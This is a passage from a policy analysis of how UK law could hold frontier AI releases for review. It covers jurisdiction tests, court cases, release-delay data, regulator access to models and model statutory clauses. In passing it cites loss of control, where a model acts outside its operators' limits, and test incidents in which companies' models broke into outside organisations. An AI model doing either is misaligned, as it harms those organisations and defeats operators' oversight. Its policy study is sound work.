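The easiest link to enforce is that the developer is established in the UK, meaning it is registered or has its main operations here. British courts can reach such a company's directors, staff and bank accounts. But this link would miss almost every frontier developer, and the largest exception, Google DeepMind, could avoid it by having its American parent release the model. The law would therefore have to cover a UK company even when another company in its group releases the model.

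The broadest link is that people in the UK can use or download the model. The European Commission has proposed a similar link in its EU Kids Act, a child-safety law. Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026) explains that the Act would apply to services with end users in the EU, wherever the provider is headquartered. But a Londoner can reach almost any American service through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. If access alone were enough, nearly every public launch in the world would be a UK release. The law should therefore excuse a developer that takes reasonable steps to keep UK users out.

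A narrower test is whether the developer aims the service at the UK. In *Lifestyle Equities v Amazon* (2024), a trade mark case, the Supreme Court held that Amazon's American website had targeted British shoppers, partly because it showed them which goods Amazon would deliver to the UK. For an AI service, the equivalent evidence would be prices in pounds, a UK sales team or contracts with British customers. The test works well for paid services but less well for open weights, because a developer that posts weights for the whole world isn't aiming at any country in particular.

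A definition based on processing on UK servers would cover a model that runs in a British data centre, even if all its customers are abroad. It would miss an American service that millions of people in Britain use, because its servers are in Virginia or Ireland. A developer can also move the processing abroad without changing anything users see. Server location matters more for enforcement, since officials can order a UK data centre to stop running a model.

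The last link is use by a UK essential service, such as a power network. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill takes this approach by letting regulators designate "critical suppliers" to essential services. Many of these services will get a model through a cloud company or inside someone else's software, so a link limited to direct customers would miss the developer. Lords Arbuthnot and Clement-Jones proposed an amendment extending the designation to supply "through one or more intermediaries". This link would still not cover misuse by anyone outside essential services, and it usually applies only after the model is in use.

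### The Online Safety Act's test

The Online Safety Act 2023 combines several of these ideas. Under section 4, a service has links with the UK in any of three situations:

- it has a significant number of UK users
- UK users are one of its target markets, or the only one
- people in the UK can use it, and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content presents a material risk of significant harm to them.

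A UK user is an individual in the UK or an organisation formed under UK law. The company's location is irrelevant, so the Act covers an American forum with no British office.

The Act doesn't define "significant number", and the phrase would cause the same trouble in a standstill as "substantial number" did in Sobel's last-resort clause. A preview for one British power company might not meet the threshold. The target-market route is more useful because it would cover a developer that deliberately sells to that company.

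The third route is circular in a standstill, because the authority would need grounds for believing that a model is dangerous before it could hold the model for the tests that would find out. The route also covers only harm from what people in the UK can encounter on the service, so it would not cover an attack on a British hospital by someone using a model in another country. Parliament could extend the test to any model that might harm people in the UK, but that would include every frontier model in the world, and the UK has no power to hold most of them.

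The Act has also proved hard to enforce abroad. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer its requests for information. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court. Ofcom can ask a British court to order payment companies to withdraw their services or internet providers to block a site. A standstill would need similar powers, but they work much better against a subscription service than against a file that people can copy.

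### *Getty Images v Stability AI*

Getty Images v Stability AI is the closest an English court has come to deciding how UK law treats a model trained abroad and downloaded in the UK. Getty, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, the London company behind Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on millions of images, including Getty's. Because copyright is territorial, Getty had to show infringement in the UK.

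Getty dropped its claim about training at the end of the trial. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, some of Stability's staff and contractors were in the UK, so copying might have happened there. But the training was complicated and the company's records were poor, which made it hard to establish what had happened where. Stability's witnesses then gave fairly convincing evidence that all the training ran on cloud servers abroad.

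That left the claim that Stability had brought an infringing copy into the UK. Getty had to prove that Stability had imported the model or dealt with it in certain other ways, that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability knew or had reason to believe it was an infringing copy (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible can be an article, but held that the model's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store any of Getty's works.

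On this point, the court decided only that importing and distributing those weights did not infringe copyright, because the weights contained no copies. It did not decide whether the training was lawful, and the judge had the order state this, as Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports. The court also did not set a general test for when a foreign launch counts as a release in the UK. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* places the hearing in November 2026, and The Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still treated the appeal as ongoing on 23 November.

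Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that Stability imported and distributed the weights in the UK only in the downloadable version, because the web version ran on servers abroad. If Getty wins the appeal, Stability might therefore avoid liability by offering only the web version. A standstill on "importing" a model would have the same gap, since it would cover downloads but not API access. The abandoned training claim also suggests that the hold should not depend on where servers are. Getty could not prove where the training had been done even after Stability had disclosed documents and its witnesses had given evidence, and an authority would have to decide before a launch.

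### Four launches

The table shows which links each launch has and how much a UK hold would achieve against three dangers: misuse by people in the UK, attacks on the UK from abroad, and loss of control, in which a model acts outside the limits its operators set.

| Launch | Links to the UK | Misuse at home | Attacks from abroad | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API blocked in the UK but sold on by a US reseller | Access by UK users; an essential service, if one buys it | Stops casual users | No effect | Keeps the model out of most UK systems |
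| Weights uploaded in France | Access by UK users | Little effect, unless the hold stops the upload | No effect, unless the hold stops the upload | Little effect, unless the hold stops the upload |
| Worldwide launch with only the UK held | Access by UK users; a service aimed at the UK | Delays most of it | No effect, and UK defenders wait | Keeps the model out of most UK systems |
| London laboratory launching only in the US | A UK-established developer | Little effect, since few people in the UK would have access | Delays attacks that use this model | Delays wide use, but not the laboratory's own use |

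In the first launch, the developer tries to comply by refusing British addresses and payment cards, but an American company with an account sells access to a firm in Leeds. Anthropic complained in 2025 about a similar workaround, saying that companies from countries where it does not sell, such as China, were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. During a hold, the developer should have to forbid its resellers from supplying UK customers and cut off any reseller it knows is doing so. If it has done both, the reseller should be in breach, not the developer. The authority could do little to a reseller with no British business, but it could still penalise the Leeds firm if that firm knew about the hold.

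The French upload is the hardest case because anyone in the UK can download the file within hours. The authority could have the host's website blocked in the UK, but people could use a VPN or find another copy. A hold would then delay law-abiding British companies but not criminals. A hold that begins after the upload is therefore probably worse than no hold, except for a narrow ban on connecting the model to essential services.

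To be useful, the hold would have to stop the upload, which means applying UK law to what a French company does in France. Merger control offers a precedent. In April 2023 the UK's competition authority blocked Microsoft from buying Activision Blizzard, though both are American companies. The companies completed the deal only in October, after the authority cleared a revised version. It is hard to complete a merger everywhere except the UK, just as it is hard to keep a published file out of the UK. Parliament could treat publication anywhere as a UK release and forbid it during a hold if the developer does business in the UK.

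France could reasonably object to a British authority delaying a French launch that complies with EU law. If other countries copied the rule, a developer might need clearance from a dozen of them before publishing anything. A developer with no British customers or assets could also ignore the hold. An agreement with the EU and the US to recognise each other's reviews would work better, but the UK cannot create one by statute.

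When a hosted model launches everywhere except the UK, the hold still prevents most use at home, because most people won't bother to evade it and few British companies will connect an uncleared model to their systems. But foreign attackers can use the model against British targets from the first day, while British defenders have to wait. Smith gives an example of what defenders might miss. In October somebody used OpenAI's tools to discover a vulnerability in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate is behind 70% of websites. The exemption for selected users is therefore particularly valuable here, because it could give British security teams the model while the general public waits.

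The London laboratory is the only one of the four cases in which a hold clearly protects the UK from people abroad. The hold keeps the model from American users as well as British ones, so nobody in America can use it against British systems. It does not stop internal use in London, which needs its own rules. The company might respond by moving the work abroad, as it might with a hold on internal use. That risk is tolerable for a hold of a few weeks but would grow with each delay.

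A clause that handles these launches might read:

> A release is a UK release if (a) it lets a person in the UK use the model or obtain its weights, unless the developer has taken reasonable steps to prevent this; (b) it makes the weights available to the public anywhere, and the developer carries on business in the UK; or (c) a company established in the UK developed the model, wherever the users are and whichever company in the group makes the release.

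Paragraph (a) would not restrict the American launch of a blocked API. Use by essential services is deliberately left out of the clause because directions to the services themselves can cover it.

### How often developers already leave out the UK

A common objection to any UK hold is that developers will launch here late or not at all. The best evidence on this is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported the study in June. It compares the availability in the US, the EU and the UK of 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for each difference.

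Developers delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. The study attributes 56 of its 68 examples mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The 68 apparently count the EU and the UK separately, since 11% and 7% of the 375 releases are about 41 and 26. Data protection law was the main regulatory cause, especially the rules on training with personal data. The study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's duties on general-purpose models had applied for only the last ten months of the period.

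The two percentages count every model equally, regardless of its importance. Meta withheld or delayed about 15% of its releases in the UK, the highest rate of the four. But the UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Delays also became less common over time, and the study found none in the UK or the EU for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. Smith cites the 7% figure as evidence that regulation is already delaying British access, but that claim fits earlier releases better than recent ones.

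The study can't be used to predict what a standstill would do. It covers four American companies, its judgements about causes are tentative because companies don't always explain their decisions, and it has not had formal peer review. More importantly, the data protection delays happened without a general rule that every model must wait for clearance. A standstill would impose such a rule on the leading models that have so far arrived on time.

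The delay would depend on when the developer applied. Suppose a review takes 60 days. A developer that submits its model 60 days before launch loses no time. One that finishes the model only 21 days before its American launch would reach the UK

60 − 21 = 39 days

after the US. The study suggests that clearer guidance on data protection may have helped to reduce delays, which is a good reason to give a hold a firm time limit and publish what the authority will test.

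### When the reviewer cannot obtain the model

A review also needs a model to test, and in September 2026 Anthropic had not given AISI access to Mythos 5.1. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic said this was because only a set of American organisations had access. De Zoete added that AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

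On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official told Politico that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". That is consistent with AISI's early test of Astra if the American tests came first.

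Infosecurity Magazine described the testing that Narayan confirmed on 12 October as a resumption. The resumption may have been only partial, because he named only Google's model, and the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Asked about it, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

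A standstill would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was offering the model only to American organisations, so there was no UK release to hold back. AISI's lack of access still left the government with less warning of what foreign users might be able to do to British systems.

A standstill runs into a problem when a developer wants to launch in the UK but its own government won't let the British authority see the model. If the time limit runs from the day the developer applies, the model may enter the UK untested. If it runs from the day the authority gets access, a foreign government, such as the US government, can decide how long British customers wait. Merger authorities face a milder version of this problem when companies hold back documents, and they can usually pause the time limit until the documents arrive. That works because the companies are able to supply the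 documents, whereas a developer can't give access that its government forbids.

The law should therefore treat a developer that refuses access differently from one that another government prevents from giving it. For the first, the hold should continue until the developer cooperates. For the second, the authority should have a fixed period in which to decide on whatever evidence it can get:

> The review period begins when the authority has the access it needs to test the model. If another government's binding order prevents that access, the authority must decide within 60 days on the evidence available, and may clear the model for limited users or uses.

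The word "binding" matters because press reports described September's intervention as a request. Without it, a developer that wanted to avoid a British review could cite an informal conversation in Washington. But an American company may find a White House request almost as hard to refuse as an order, so the authority should be able to accept a request as a good reason if the US government confirms it in writing.

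The available evidence could include the American government's test results, if it will share them. These might be very good on cyberattacks, but the British authority could not check them, and the American government may prioritise different risks. AISI could also buy an ordinary account once the model launches in the US, if the developer accepts foreign customers. The American order of June 2026 on two Anthropic models did not allow that. With an ordinary account, AISI could test only what the public can obtain with the safeguards on, which is not enough to clear the weights for publication.

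## One event, a series of events or a duty on the developer

Even when UK law applies to a launch and the authority can test the model, Parliament has to decide how many times the authority may refuse. A statute could let the authority decide once, either at public launch or when the first outsider gets access. It could also let the authority decide again each time access widens, or put the whole company under supervision from training onwards.

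### Four model clauses

The latest of these holds waits for the public:

> A developer must not make a frontier model generally available until the authority has cleared it. A model is generally available if any member of the public who accepts the developer's terms and pays any fee can use it or download its weights, whatever the developer calls the release.

This definition would have covered the "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. An earlier hold begins with the first outsider:

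> A developer must not let anyone outside the company use a frontier model, alone or inside a product, or obtain its weights, until the authority has cleared the model. This does not apply to the authority, AISI or an exempt evaluator.

Under either clause the authority decides once, and the developer can then widen access without asking again. A series of holds takes that freedom away:

> A developer must obtain a separate clearance before it (a) opens a frontier model to anyone who can sign up; (b) makes the weights available outside the company; or (c) makes a change, such as relaxing a safeguard, that takes the model outside its last clearance. It must give the authority ten working days' notice before giving selected users access within the permitted limits, and the authority may object. A person who modifies a cleared model beyond the limits of its clearance also needs a new clearance.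 The authority may refuse one step without withdrawing an earlier clearance.

The fourth clause applies to a company and relies on a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them.

> A company that spends more than the threshold on developing general-purpose AI must keep an up-to-date safety case for every frontier model it trains, uses or releases. It must notify the authority before it starts a large training run, relies on a model for internal work, or takes any other step likely to add a substantial capability or risk. The authority may order the company to halt a step if the safety case is inadequate.

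This clause contains no automatic hold. The company may go ahead unless the authority tells it to stop.

### The case for regulating companies

The spending threshold follows a proposal by Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House science office, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they argue that the law should cover large AI developers, and that model size should not decide who has duties. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year developing broadly capable AI.

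They think training compute is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved mainly because it spent longer working on each question. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in SB 1047. Compute is also becoming harder to count. Jurisdictions could differ on whether a developer should include the computing it used to generate training data, or count a failed run twice if it restarts from an earlier copy.

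Some dangers also don't come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that does. Neither may be especially dangerous alone, but the two together might be. A foreign state could also steal a valuable training method from a developer, and no review of the developer's models would reveal the weakness that allowed the theft. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulating each product makes more sense for medicines, which seldom become riskier after they leave the factory.

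A company-based law would also avoid much of the argument over when an update becomes a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies, and disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious added risk. These duties would apply whether the developer called the result a new model or an update.

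This works well for disclosure but less well for a standstill, because whoever is bound by a hold must know what they may not do on a particular day. A developer could dispute what counts as a "major decision", just as it could dispute what counts as a "substantially modified" model under SB 53. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim to settle that. They leave the duties open, from publishing information to inspections as strict as those at nuclear power plants. Their argument is about who the rules should cover, and a spending threshold could be combined with any of the four clauses.

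A company might try to avoid the threshold by splitting its spending between subsidiaries. Banking law already deals with this by treating companies under common control as one, and so few companies work at the frontier that the split would be obvious. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more concerned by the objection that dangerous skills may spread to developers far below the threshold, and they admit that they have no very good answer to it.

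### Safety cases before training

A duty on the developer can begin before a model is finished. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed making safety cases before frontier training continues. The academic paper *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

A safety case made before training can't include tests of the model itself, so it has to rely on evidence about earlier models and on the developer's security, containment and monitoring. At later checkpoints the developer can add tests of the unfinished model, so a safety case that it must renew during training is more useful than one it writes only at the start.

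The developer still writes the case, and the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He also points out that Anthropic already has a framework for SB 53 alongside its own scaling policy. The word "inadequate" in the fourth clause would also need published criteria. The American advocacy group ARI complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases on criteria it hasn't specified.

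### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no specific incident or concern prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Smaller research projects continue. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security in January (Mynavi News, 2026, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*).

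Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is using the delay to move more than 100 people to safety work, on top of dozens who had already moved. It has also set up restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

News reports differed on which step Anthropic had delayed. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported both a pause in general release and a delayed start to pre-training, while most other coverage mentioned only the training. A statute with the wording "pause the model" would leave the same doubt about which step it restricted.

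Amodei called a six-week delay substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This is only slight evidence that delay costs a developer little, since many things affect one day's share price. We can also learn little from the delay about how a legal duty would work, because Anthropic chose the date and the standard it had to meet, and no British official could have stopped it from starting in November.

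In the same announcement, Amodei proposed legislation that goes much further than a hold on release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". But he wants companies to assess risks before they train a new frontier model or start using it internally, and regulators to be able to block either step.

Amodei also proposes a narrow standstill on one internal use. After a large gain in capability, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve its successor, and the authority could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself. During that time, its researchers may use the model for safety and security work if the company has found it safe for internal use. The trial wait is less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum Amodei wants in law, though Anthropic's rivals don't have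 to wait at all.

### Cost, secrecy and reach

A duty that reaches into training needs more officials than a check at launch does. Under OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for American law, a government centre would have to evaluate each model before release, but it could not block the model, and the developer could launch if the centre missed its deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that the strength of this requirement would therefore depend on the centre's staffing. The UK starts with more money. According to WSOC-TV (2026), the American centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget.

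Khan also warns that compulsory audits and evaluations could impose costs on start-ups just as they reach the frontier. A threshold of $1 billion would exempt most of them, and the authority could pay for the first review of any company that only just exceeds it.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, but thezvi reports that the companies are withholding some of it to protect their intellectual property. Their concern is legitimate, because every outsider who sees a training method could leak it. Khan's remedy for published reports would help here too. The developer would give the regulator a complete confidential copy, so an official could check what the developer removed from the public one.

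A British stop order would have little force over training abroad. The authority could still refuse to clear a model for the UK until the developer handed over the safety case it made before training. That would give developers who want British customers a reason to keep proper records, although officials would see those records only after training had finished.

### Seven cases

The table follows one model through seven situations. It assumes that an American company with British customers built the model, and that the authority cleared each step it reviewed.

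| Case | Public-launch hold | First-access hold | Series of holds | Company duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preview for twenty selected firms | No hold | Hold | Ten days' notice; the authority may object | Notice; the authority may order a stop |
| API launch after the preview | Hold | No second hold | Hold | Notice; the authority may order a stop |
| Weights published after the API launch | No second hold | No second hold | Hold | Notice, but a stop order may come too late |
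| Agent doing research inside the company | No hold | No hold | No hold | Notice; the authority may order a stop |
| Change to a live model's instructions | No hold | No hold | Hold, if the developer knows it is relaxing a safeguard | The company must have checks, but nobody outside reviews each edit |
| Small firm's fine-tune in a dangerous skill | No hold | No hold | Hold, if the firm comes forward | No duty on the firm |
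| Later version launched only in the US, with UK users blocked | No hold | No hold | No hold | Information at most |

The next table scores the designs on these cases.

| Design | Cases missed, out of seven | Reviews | Ease of detecting a breach | Ease of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-launch hold | 6 | 1 | Easy | Easy |
| First-access hold | 6 | 1 | Moderate | Moderate |
| Series of holds | 3 | Up to 4, and one short check | Moderate | Hard |
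| Company duty | 3 | At least 5 short checks | Hard | Moderate |

A case is missed if the authority could not have stopped it, and half missed if the authority could have stopped only some versions of it. Each single hold stops one act. If a developer skips the preview, the first-access hold covers the API launch or the download instead, so it does better than its score suggests. The series misses the internal agent and the American launch, and half misses the instruction change and the fine-tune. The company duty misses the fine-tune and the American launch, and half misses the instruction change and the weights.

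The series and the company duty therefore tie at three cases each, but their gaps differ. The company duty covers the internal agent, while the series gives much better protection against weights that nobody can take back. Those two cases count equally in the tie, but they may not be equally serious. Recent incidents support some control over development. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists six incidents or warnings from July to September 2026. In four of them, a company's models had broken into outside organisations during tests. None of the three holds on release would have prevented those break-ins.

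Each single hold needs one review in this sequence. The series needs one for the API and one for the weights, and possibly two more for the instruction change and the fine-tune. The preview needs only a short check. Under the company duty, the authority receives notice of the training run, the internal agent, the preview, the API launch and the weights.

Suppose that five companies each release three frontier models a year, and that a first review takes two months. A single hold would then need

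15 × 2 = 30 months of work,

or two and a half teams working all year. If each model under the series also had a one-month review of its weights and another of a later change, the total would be

15 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 60 months,

or five teams. The company duty would produce at least 75 notices a year. Each might need only a few days of work, but the staff would have to know the companies well enough to spot the one that mattered.

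The three options differ in how easily officials can detect a breach. If the standstill restricts one event, anyone can see a public launch. A private preview is less visible, though dozens of customers are hard to keep quiet. If it restricts a series of events, officials can easily see an API or a download but may never hear about a relaxed filter or a small firm's fine-tune. Breaches of a duty on the developer are the hardest to find because the evidence is inside the company.

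A developer can avoid a public-launch hold for months by inviting more and more selected customers. A first-access hold is harder to avoid, since the developer would have to pass its customers off as testers. But it can get clearance for a small, carefully supervised preview and then launch to everyone. Restricting a series of events would prevent this, provided that the authority compares each change with the last version it reviewed. A large company can't easily escape the spending threshold in the fourth clause, but it may be able to satisfy the authority with a well-written safety case even if its practice is much worse than the document describes.

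### How long before the event a developer must notify

A law with an automatic hold doesn't need a minimum notice period for the act it restricts. The EU's merger rules set no deadline for notifying a deal, because a late notification delays only the companies' own deal. Similarly, if an API launch or a publication of weights had to wait for a 60-day review, an AI developer that notified late would delay only its own release.

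However, developers often finish a model only weeks before launch, so waiting for the final version would delay them. The authority should start on a near-final copy and insist on at least 14 days with the final version. A developer that provides the near-final copy 60 days before launch and the final version 14 days before launch faces no delay, unless the final version scores much higher. Mistral Large 4 improved a great deal in three weeks, so this could happen fairly often.

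Fixed notice periods matter more for acts that no automatic hold covers:

| Act | Notice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | 30 days | Planning takes months, so the developer knows the date |
| Access for selected users | 10 working days | The authority can object without using up much of defenders' head start |
| First reliance on a model inside the company | Before it begins, with no waiting period | Use grows gradually, and a wait would delay evidence the reviewer needs |
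| Change to a cleared model | 5 working days, unless an approved plan covers it | The authority has to decide whether the change needs a review |

The law also has to settle what happens when the authority misses its deadline. OpenAI's June blueprint would let the developer launch. That is tolerable for an API, because the authority can still order the developer to close it. For a release of model weights, the authority should be able to extend the review once, by 30 days, if it publishes its reasons. Without a final limit, an overworked authority could block the release indefinitely.

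### What a developer may do during a hold

Merger law distinguishes preparing for a merger from completing it. In 2018, the EU's Court of Justice held that a Danish accounting firm did not breach the standstill by giving notice to leave KPMG's network before it had clearance to merge with Ernst & Young, because leaving the network did not contribute to the change of control. By the same reasoning, an AI developer should breach a hold only when it lets an outsider use the model or gives an outsider a copy of the weights that the developer can't control.

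Announcements should remain lawful. A ban would keep customers from planning, and it would be awkward for a listed company such as Anthropic, which may have to tell investors about important products. But a promised date puts pressure on officials, so developers should state in every announcement that release depends on clearance.

Sales contracts can follow the same rule. A developer may take orders if the contract makes delivery conditional on clearance and entitles customers to a refund if clearance isn't granted. Heavy contractual penalties for a late launch would give the developer a reason to ignore the hold, so the law should make them unenforceable for time spent under review.

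Copying the weights to a cloud partner's servers is riskier, because each copy is another target for thieves. But forbidding it would add a delay of days or weeks after clearance while the partner prepared its machines. The developer should therefore be free to place copies with a partner that runs the model on its behalf, if the authority knows where the copies are and no customer can use them.

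The developer should also keep the file off public download sites, even in a private folder. One mistaken click could release it for good, and the upload might take only an hour or two after clearance anyway. A clause might read:

During a hold, a developer may announce the model, take orders and prepare servers if (a) each announcement and contract makes release conditional on clearance; (b) no outsider can use the model, except under an exemption; and (c) the authority knows where every copy of the weights outside the company is held. The developer must not place the weights on a public download site or a customer's machines.

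### Who favours which point of control

Developers disagree about how much power a government should have over releases. In June 2026, OpenAI wanted an agency to evaluate models before release, without the power to block them. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on American aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests, as Khan notes. Since then both companies have moved towards controls on training. OpenAI has been more cautious about its own internal use. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's risk process to models it has deployed externally and "in some cases internally". Both companies have an interest in rules that their smaller rivals would find harder to meet, which is a reason to check their proposals but not to dismiss them.

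Advocates of open models have the most to gain from a single clearance at public launch. If the standstill restricted a series of events, a developer that planned to publish its weights would face a second review that a closed rival would not. Mistral argues that customers need models nobody can switch off, so its supporters would resist the second review. People who think a model should be only as open as its demonstrated safety allows could accept a second review if it were quick.

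ControlAI wants controls to start earliest, at development, because a superintelligent system could be dangerous before anyone releases it. American supporters of a ban on superintelligence share this view. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Democratic congressman Greg Casar's reply to Amodei's essay that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that, according to Mondaq, would also suspend AI development more generally until the US has safety regulations.

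The business committee's position is closest to combining a series of events with a duty on the developer. SCL reports that the committee insists on safeguards during development as well as after deployment, which would cover failures in training and testing that a check at launch misses. Its call for reassessment after material changes fits the series approach.

Independent researchers take different positions. Stix and colleagues, and Kwon and Casper, focus on internal use because companies use their strongest models internally first. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate the company because technical definitions go out of date. Khan is more worried that officials will receive duties before anyone has built the tests they need, particularly for loss of control. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no American law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices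 to be adequate for the risks. This also matters for the timing debate, because an authority that could check a model at every stage would still have to clear it if there were no standard to hold it to.
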